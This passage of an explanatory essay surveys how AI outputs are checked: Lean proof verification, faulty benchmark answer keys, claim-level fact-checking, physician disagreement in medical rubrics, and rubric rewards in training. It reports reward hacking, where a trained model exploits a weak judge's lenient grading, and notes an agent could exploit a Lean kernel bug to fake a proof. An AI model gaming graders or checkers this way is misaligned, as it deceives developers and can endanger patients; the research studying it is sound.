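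In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes attacking a verified Lean version of zlib with automatically generated inputs. The application code had no memory faults in 105 million runs, but the programmer found two bugs outside the proofs. One could let an attacker disable the program, and nobody had written a specification to prevent it. The other was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

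### Seventeen million lines and a short statement

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. It states that all of these points have a real part of ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct.

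The certification follows four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how far to trust such proofs:

1. Is the formal statement right? It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. Does it prove that statement and no other? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
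4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Machines can check a formal proof, but not whether its formal statement matches the intended theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in its 17 million lines. One checker checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

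Proof checkers can have bugs too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and links to two accounts of kernel bugs from August 2026. An agent might in principle exploit such a bug to "prove" something false, which would be another form of test gaming. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

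Lean's developers responded with more checkers, including one called con-leche that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Because a fault in Lean's compiler could still undermine con-leche, they also made a version in Rust. A false theorem would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a bug.

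A person still has to judge the statement, but it is short. The release proves the hypothesis and four related theorems, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines of statement for all five. A shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, appeared on 25 November, and it leaves a reader the same few lines to examine.

Experts can get even a one-line theorem statement wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do no harm, since nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous.

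Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that their first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude the point 1, where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and if its arbitrary value there had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians noticed the omission, but it made no difference because the value turned out to be about −0.977. The omission was easy to repair because everyone involved agreed on what the hypothesis was supposed to mean.

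Mathematical statements can be long too. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones. Sometimes the formal code doesn't contain the theorem. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 results. By Xena's count, about 38 of those files don't include the main theorem of the paper they accompany, though OpenAI had not claimed that they did.

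### When the requirement is long

Most software is closer to the classification than to the Riemann hypothesis, and it has further difficulties. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what Riemann's statement meant, and they had already defined its terms in a library that many other proofs use. A bug report is new, often vague, and relies on unwritten expectations. The Django ticket about flush did not mention outputs that lacked a flush method or had already closed. Users may also change their minds, and then the specification has to change.

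Verification has also been labour-intensive. Yan and colleagues cite about 220 hours for two computer scientists to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs, and about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel. Much of this labour goes into writing annotations for the verifier. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a list. Its precondition and postcondition take one line each, but the verifier needs 34 lines of supporting definitions, invariants and hints.

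AI models are taking over the work of writing proofs. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, which included models as old as Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 31.4% of 303 C functions passed verification, and nearly all the errors came from the models' unfamiliarity with the verifier. Claude Opus 4.8 had much less trouble proving its own programs correct in *SWE-Proof*, although it used different verifiers. As proofs take less work to write, more of the remaining work lies in deciding what to prove and checking that the specification matches it.

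Engineers can often prove one short property that nobody disputes instead of specifying everything. For example, they have used VeriFast to prove that a Linux device driver and two smart-card programs never divide by zero or access memory illegally. The shop could try to prove that a discount never raises a total, which would expose its mistake without anyone describing the rest of the shop.

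## Factual and medical claims that resist mechanical checking

The shop's rule about discounts concerns numbers inside a program, so a proof can settle it. But if the shop were a pharmacy and its website said a tablet was safe during pregnancy, neither a proof about the code nor running the website would show whether that was true. The evidence has to come from outside the computer, through experiments, records and people who know the subject.

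AI developers automate such checks mainly by comparing an answer with a key written in advance, or by splitting the answer into separate claims and looking for evidence about each one.

### Comparing an answer with a key

An answer key does the same job as the expected value in a unit test. Comparing an answer with the key is simplest when the answer is a number, but even then a model may write "35" or "the answer is 35". Many benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compared its judge with exact matching on questions whose answers are whole numbers. Simple rules could find a final answer in only 74% of the runs, but in those runs exact matching and the judge agreed 99.3% of the time.

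Answers written in sentences are harder to compare. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) uses questions about statutes, each with an official answer, and compares a model judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with people's verdicts. The judge and the people agreed 88.3% of the time. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and 3% of those they considered incorrect, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 26. The estimates of this multiplier for SWE-bench's tests were between 1.9 and 2.8. But the people relied on the same official answers as the judge, so the high ratio shows only that the judge can tell whether an answer matches the official one, which may itself be wrong.

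Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects, deliberately separates grading an answer from solving the problem. According to the paper that describes it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the judge must decide only whether the final answer matches the key, without trying to solve the problem or arguing for another answer. This stops the judge from replacing an expert's answer with its own guess, but the judge also repeats any mistake in the key.

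Adding more judges doesn't solve this. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge needed for teaching young children to read, takes a majority vote of three judges from different companies, but all three use the same lists of expected answers. The benchmark's developers noticed that some lists lacked valid synonyms after many models kept giving the same unlisted answer.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

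HLE's creators wanted every question to have one unambiguous answer. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It estimated that nearly 29 percent of the answers were wrong, with a margin of error of 3.7 points either way (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

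One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asked how long a sterile single-dose ampoule stays usable after opening. The listed answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

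HLE's creators then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, compared with their estimate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They calculated that the 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

That last figure falls just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%, so the two sides' evidence is closer than their headline numbers are. They differ mainly over how to settle a disagreement. HLE's creators use several reviewers and let the question's author reply, because one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. This is sensible, although an author may be inclined to defend a mistaken answer. Even at the lower figure, nearly one in five answer keys is in doubt.

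HLE's selection process probably made this worse. A question went to review only if leading models failed to answer it correctly, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass, because the filter counts a model's correct answer as a failure. If 3% of submitted questions had wrong keys and all of those passed, along with 16% of the sound questions, about 16% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys. Expert reviewers could have removed them, but they weren't required to check each solution in full.

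Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to verify all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 as written, revised 1,143 and classed 689 (28%) as uncertain. The rules for approval were strict, so a question could fail to be approved as written even if its answer was right. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

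Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain if, for example, its answer depended on an unusual assumption or experts still disagreed after review. This group is the most informative because HLE was supposed to exclude open-ended and subjective questions.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol. In four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. The table shows the causes they gave.

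| Benchmark | Questions examined | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics questions) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of 250 cases. Most of the graders' mistakes came from programs that compare formulas by fixed rules. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the model's answer was *P*/(3√6) and the answer key had √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grader gave the model no credit.

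After the physicists removed the 86 faulty HLE questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% on the full set to 78.7% on the rest. This rise is weak evidence by itself, since dropping questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not they are faulty. A fifth benchmark, on condensed matter physics, gives better evidence because the physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one. The score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. However, the reviewers could see the model's responses, and a persuasive wrong answer may have swayed some of them.

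One question repaired in the sixth benchmark, CritPt, had asked for an energy without specifying which of two standard conventions to use for the particles' spin. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, so this small omission could easily make a correct calculation fail to match the key.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid such problems by collecting 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists and turning formulas into numbers wherever possible. For instance, one contributor had asked for the general rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light in a material. The final version supplies the properties of the material and the particle and asks for two numbers, which a program can easily compare and nobody is likely to guess.

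GPT-6 Astra matched the final key on 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The model's answer was correct in every such case.

This process finds only the errors in the key that the model doesn't share. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so a model and the key could share a mistake, as Weyuker's pseudo-oracles can. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept each convention the models had used.

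As with overly strict software tests, errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, 5% of the keys are wrong, and a wrong answer never matches a wrong key, then about 71% of the model's answers marked wrong are correct. At that level of accuracy, it makes sense to check the key first when an answer is rejected.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most answers to factual questions are too long and varied to compare with a key. The other method breaks an answer into small claims and checks each one:

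1. A language model splits the answer into statements that each contain one fact.
2. It replaces words such as "he" or "that year" so that each statement makes sense by itself.
3. A program searches the web or a fixed collection of documents for evidence.
4. A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The score is usually the number of supported claims divided by the total.

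FActScore, an early version of the method, was designed for biographies. SAFE extended the method to other subjects, and VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could in principle settle.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that all three give credit for true claims that have nothing to do with the question. If someone asks when a chemist was born and gets the wrong year followed by nine true facts about chemistry, the answer scores 90%. When Amatya and colleagues excluded irrelevant claims, the scores of systems that gave long answers fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

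They also compared five ways of training models to be more factual. Changing the source of evidence, the model judge or the number of facts expected in a full answer affected the scores more than any of the five methods. Comparing factuality scores therefore means little unless the systems were scored with the same set-up.

To test how well models check facts, researchers need claims that people have already labelled. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. More than a quarter of the questions were about medicine and health. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from a list of accountable publishers, such as government bodies and newspapers, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim.

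| Annotators' verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence supported the claim | 48.6% |
| Evidence contradicted it | 13.1% |
| Not enough evidence either way | 29.2% |
| Not a claim that evidence could settle, such as an opinion | 9.1% |

The annotators could therefore settle only about 62% of the claims. When two more people relabelled a sample of 50 using the same passages as the first annotators, all the labels matched on 94% of the claims. This shows that people can read evidence consistently, but the test didn't check whether they would find the same evidence themselves.

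All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking extra information. If the question is whether ambulances are free in Japan, "calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee" is a direct answer (and wrong), while a remark about hospital charges is extra information. The mix of verdicts doesn't explain the gap, because it was similar in both groups. About 22% of the claims that annotators could either support or contradict were false in each group, and the share with too little evidence was also nearly the same. Only a quarter of all claims were direct answers, so average accuracy across all claims overstates how well the models check the ones that matter most.

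The answers to 46% of the questions could also change over time, for instance when a company changes a policy, so Niwa and colleagues give each label a date. If a label had no date, a checker could contradict it and still be right about the present.

Splitting a claim into parts can make it easier to check. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting improved a checker's accuracy on all five sets of claims, by between 0.2 and 25.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on scientific claims, which often pack several facts into one sentence. The method judged each claim by the majority verdict on its parts, which is questionable because a claim with two true parts and one false part is false.

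The splitting step can also change what a claim means. *CREDENCE* gives an example in which FActScore turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found similar problems with medical evidence. One source reported that melatonin reduced the side effects of chemotherapy in "some studies", and the model turned this into a general link. In other cases it left out the size of an effect, so a reader couldn't tell a large benefit from a trivial one. A checker given only the shortened claim may reject a careful sentence or approve a misleading one.

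*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, finds that several important steps have no stated criterion of correctness. Researchers have written a great deal about how to match a new claim with one already checked and how to explain a verdict, but they haven't defined what would make a match or an explanation correct.

### Whether a source supports the claim

A program can catch only some citation errors. It can look up a title in a catalogue to catch an invented paper, and it can search the paper to check that a quotation appears there. Deciding whether the paper supports the claim requires understanding both, including any conditions in the paper that the claim leaves out.

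In two of the physics studies, models misapplied material from real papers. Chandra and colleagues set one problem in four spacetime dimensions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found a closely related paper that used five and applied its formulas without adapting them. In one of the HLE questions that Ansari and colleagues examined, three of GPT-5.6 Sol's four attempts took a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. Both papers are correct on the point in question, and a program that checked only whether the references were genuine would have passed all these answers.

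Sources on the right subject don't always settle a claim either. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had an average of more than nine pages to consult for each claim, and only two claims had none. They still couldn't settle 29% of the claims, because the pages neither supported nor contradicted them.

Reliable sources can also mislead people who read them quickly. FutureHouse thought the mistake about ampoules might have come from a slide on a pharmacy board's website that seems to apply the one-hour limit to ampoules. An AI research tool could cite that slide, and its answer would appear well supported.

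### Grading medical answers with rubrics

A good answer to a health question often has no single correct wording, and it may need to do several things. If someone with chest pain asks an AI model what to do, the answer should recommend emergency care, mention the symptoms that make it urgent and avoid a confident diagnosis. A rubric can assign points to each of these, usually more for the important ones, and a model judge scores the answer against it. Developers can use the score to compare or train models.

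OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) works this way, using realistic conversations and physician-written criteria. OpenAI also asked physicians to grade responses to test whether its model judge, GPT-4.1, could be trusted. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but how reassuring that is depends on how well physicians agree.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, each a yes or no on whether a response met one criterion. In most cases two physicians judged the same response against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

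Disagreement between physicians limits any automatic grader, because when two physicians give opposite verdicts, the grader can match only one. Even a grader that always matched the physicians when they agreed would match an individual physician only about 89% of the time.

Rubrics don't always produce this much disagreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of criteria and agreed on 94.5% of their verdicts. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The same kind of correction gives only about 0.36 for HealthBench. The model judge in *BLUEX v2* agreed with the two people 87.0% and 89.5% of the time, and its mistakes were more often too lenient than strict. Exam answers probably leave less room for dispute, because teachers have already decided what a student should know.

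### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the yes-or-no judgements came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the judgement | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row shows that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so choosing different graders would do little to reduce it.

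The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses, since some meet a criterion and others don't. The published figures allow a rough separation. For a yes-or-no judgement, the variation between two physicians looking at the same response is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variation is 0.18. Disagreement about the same response therefore accounts for around 60% of the total, and differences between responses judged on the same criterion account for a little over 20%.

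Most attempts to predict the physicians' disagreement failed. Medical specialty and the length of the criterion hardly helped, and the best model using text features scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality, partly because there can be little disagreement about a response that nearly everyone passes.

In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some conversations as lacking information or being unclear, and others as involving real medical ambiguity. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when there was no uncertainty. For example, odds of 1 to 5 in a clear case would rise to about 1 to 2 in a case with missing information. Medical ambiguity by itself made no measurable difference.

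A plausible explanation for this surprising result is that when the medical evidence is unclear, physicians can still agree that a good answer should make that clear. But when a patient hasn't mentioned their age or what medicines they take, one physician may want the model to ask first, while another may be content with general advice. Consistent with this, criteria about seeking more context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%.

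Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that giving graders fuller information could reduce disagreement. They didn't test this, and missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the reasons for the disagreement remain unknown.

### When physicians score lower than models

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more uniform benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with exactly 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. Either GPT-5.1, which supplies the main scores, or a smaller model trained on physicians' verdicts can apply the criteria. Short, specific criteria may make automated grading more consistent, but someone still has to decide what a score means.

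The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Those answers, graded by other physicians, met 34% of the criteria.

Every model scored higher than the physicians. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.1 graded the models and people graded the physicians. But Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as the stricter of their two judges, so lenient grading probably doesn't explain the gap. The models may have given fuller advice. Physicians also tend to write briefly and leave out what seems obvious, which loses points on a checklist even when the advice is sound.

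Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average as a threshold for a second score. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero, and each criterion from the tenth onwards adds 1/21 of the full mark. An answer that meets 15 criteria therefore scores 6/21, or 29%, rather than 50%. On this scale the models scored between 17.8% and 32.9%.

The threshold stops an answer from earning credit for a few scattered points, but it doesn't identify dangerous answers. Because the criteria have equal weight, missing a drug allergy counts against an answer no more than leaving out a minor detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the threshold as a standard for clinical safety.

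### What a program can check in medicine

Some parts of a medical decision are as easy to check as a unit test. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and the usual dose of a medicine is 15 milligrams per kilogram. A program can calculate that the dose should be 180 milligrams and reject an answer of 1,800. Here are some other examples:

| Part of the decision | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
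|---|---|---|
| Dose | The arithmetic and the maximum amount | Whether the child needs the medicine |
| Drug interactions | Whether a database lists a conflict between two drugs | Whether the benefit justifies a known risk |
| Guideline threshold | Whether a test result is above the cut-off | Whether the guideline suits a patient with several illnesses |

Automated prescription checks are worth having because a mistake in a dose can kill. But they work only on what the record contains. If a child's weight is recorded wrongly, or a patient takes a herbal remedy that nobody wrote down, the program may approve a dangerous prescription.

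A correct final decision can also come from poor reasoning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulations in which an agent has to renew a prescription, investigate an acute illness or adjust a dose. The agent starts with incomplete information, receives a small penalty for each question it asks and then chooses an action. The simulated patient has a known condition, so a program can calculate the best sequence of questions and score the final action exactly.

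Agents rewarded only for the final action often learned to stop asking questions too early. In one simulated case of severe abdominal pain, the best strategy was to gather four findings before choosing emergency treatment, but an agent trained this way made its decision after one. Such an agent can miss a rare emergency and still do well on average, because most patients have common, mild problems. Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results in the diagnostic task. However, the test set for this task contained only two high-risk cases, so it gives little idea of how often these failures would occur.

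Murphy and Saenz could check everything because they had invented the patients. They note that real care involves incomplete records, unreliable answers from patients, and disagreement among clinicians, none of which their simulations include.

### Patient outcomes

The final test of medical advice is what happens to the patient, but this evidence often comes late. It may take years to find out whether a drug prevented a stroke. The evidence is also incomplete, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under different advice. If a patient recovers after following an AI model's suggestion, the suggestion may have helped, or the patient might have recovered without it.

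A programmer can run the old and new versions of a program on the same input, but medical researchers have to compare groups of similar patients, preferably assigned at random. For rare harms, the groups must be very large. Suppose 1% of patients come to serious harm and an AI tool would reduce this to 0.8%. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company updates the model during the trial, the result may no longer apply to the version in use.

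In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

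This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, since it comes from real patients and includes clinicians who ignored the tool's warnings. But reviewing physicians decided what counted as an error, so the main result still relies on the kind of judgement that divided physicians in HealthBench. Random disagreement between reviewers would affect both groups and is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Most primary-care patients get better whatever care they receive, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect with that measure.

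### Four reasons why claims resist checking

Medical and factual claims can be hard to check for different reasons, and a method that addresses one reason may not help with another. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to restart a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat who recently had a serious bleed. The drug would lower the risk of a stroke but raise the risk of another bleed.

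| Reason | How it arises here | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed answer | Specialists disagree about how soon to restart | More research, or a grader that accepts several answers |
| Missing information | The record doesn't show what caused the bleed | Asking the patient or ordering a test |
| Delayed outcome | A stroke might happen in five years, or never | A large trial with a long follow-up |
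| Values in the criterion | Some patients fear a stroke more than a bleed | Asking the patient, and stating whose preferences the score uses |

Missing information is often the easiest kind of uncertainty to fix, and the only kind that Borgohain and Mariathas could link to more disagreement. A second opinion may help with the first reason but not the third, because a panel of experts can agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

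Questions of value are different because more facts wouldn't settle them. Suppose researchers knew that treating 100 such patients would prevent three strokes and cause four serious bleeds. Treatment would do more harm than good if a stroke is as bad as a bleed, but more good than harm if a stroke is twice as bad. A program can do this calculation once someone decides how much weight to give each outcome. Murphy and Saenz likewise had to decide how many points each action was worth before their program could mark any action as correct.

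## Training and grading with rubrics and model judges

Rubric writers also have to decide how much each criterion is worth. HealthBench uses the resulting score only to measure a finished model, but developers also use rubric scores as training rewards.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A training rubric gives each yes-or-no criterion a weight, which is positive for a desirable feature and negative for an undesirable one. A model judge decides whether each criterion holds. The answer earns the weight of every desirable feature it has and of every undesirable one it avoids. The reward is the share of the available points that it earns:

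*R* = (Σ⁺ *wg* + Σ⁻ |*w*|(1 − *g*)) / Σ |*w*|

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge's answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Σ⁺ sums over the desirable criteria and Σ⁻ over the undesirable ones, so *R* lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone with chest pain asks what to do, and the model writes three answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
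| Recommends emergency care | 5 | yes: 5 | yes: 5 | no: 0 |
| Names the symptoms that make chest pain urgent | 3 | yes: 3 | no: 0 | yes: 3 |
| Gives a confident diagnosis | −2 | no: 2 | yes: 0 | no: 2 |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, so the model learns to write answers more like A. B and C get the same reward, even though C could lead to someone's death, because points for minor criteria can make up for a serious failure.

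The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Answer C might say that chest pain "can be serious", and the judge might count that as recommending emergency care, which would raise C's reward from 0.5 to 1. Another answer might satisfy the whole rubric and also tell the patient to double the dose of a medicine. Even a perfect judge would give it a reward of 1, because no criterion mentions doses. That reward is like a proof that a program meets an incomplete specification.

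### Rubrics as Rewards

The method took its current form in July 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used a separate weighted rubric for each question as the training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They point out that training on unit tests is a special case of their method, with a single criterion that a program can check. Rubrics themselves are much older, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces them to educational assessment.

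Language models wrote the rubrics from existing reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria in each rubric. Criteria labelled "essential" had a weight of 1, "important" 0.7 and "optional" 0.3, while avoiding a listed pitfall had a weight of 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

One experiment compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. For the rubric-based rewards, a model judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up fixed weights.

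| What the judge had during training | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The rubric helped, but a reference answer alone provided nearly two-thirds of the gain from the first row to the best. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to that objection, and training with rubrics gave scores there up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain ratings.

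### A weak judge and a strong one

Gunjal and other researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, later studied how models exploit these rewards in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with two runs in each subject that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model.

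A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but supplied no rewards. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreed with the panel's majority before training | Gave credit that the majority refused | Newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected |
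|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28% throughout |

The last column is much higher than the one before it because it leaves out every criterion that the judge refused or had already credited. The weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so the model was still getting better at satisfying the judge, and the rising share did not only mean that genuine gains were running out. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

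Training with the weak judge still raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, but the score then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper says the model lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores give about a fifth.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6%. A developer who watched only the weak judge's rewards would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and found three recurring errors:

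1. The judge accepts part of a requirement (36.0%). For example, a criterion asks for three warning signs and the answer gives two.
2. The judge treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it (34.6%), as with "can be serious" in answer C.
3. The judge accepts something related but different (29.4%), such as advice to see a doctor this week in place of emergency care.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both.

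The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the 15% to 28% that the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence of its weakness doesn't come only from the panel's judgments.

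Running a panel of three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so the researchers looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the model learned. In the runs with the weak judge, it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

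This test also showed that the model could already meet most of the criteria. When the original model could see the rubric, the panel gave it a score of 0.75 in medicine. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in view. Coding agents in *SWE-Proof* likewise did much better when they received a correct specification.

### What the rubrics left out

A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 questions to compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they graded without them.

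Without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained model higher only for completeness, which rose from 4.6 to 5.6 out of 7. Factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but they can't list every way it might mislead. A model can therefore score higher by adding facts, warnings and headings, even if some of the additions are wrong. This explanation remains untested because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with heavier penalties.

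The comparison may also exaggerate the harm. The panel had no rubric for each question, but its general instructions included conciseness among five qualities to rate and required a long answer with several errors to score below a short, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No people compared the two sets of answers.

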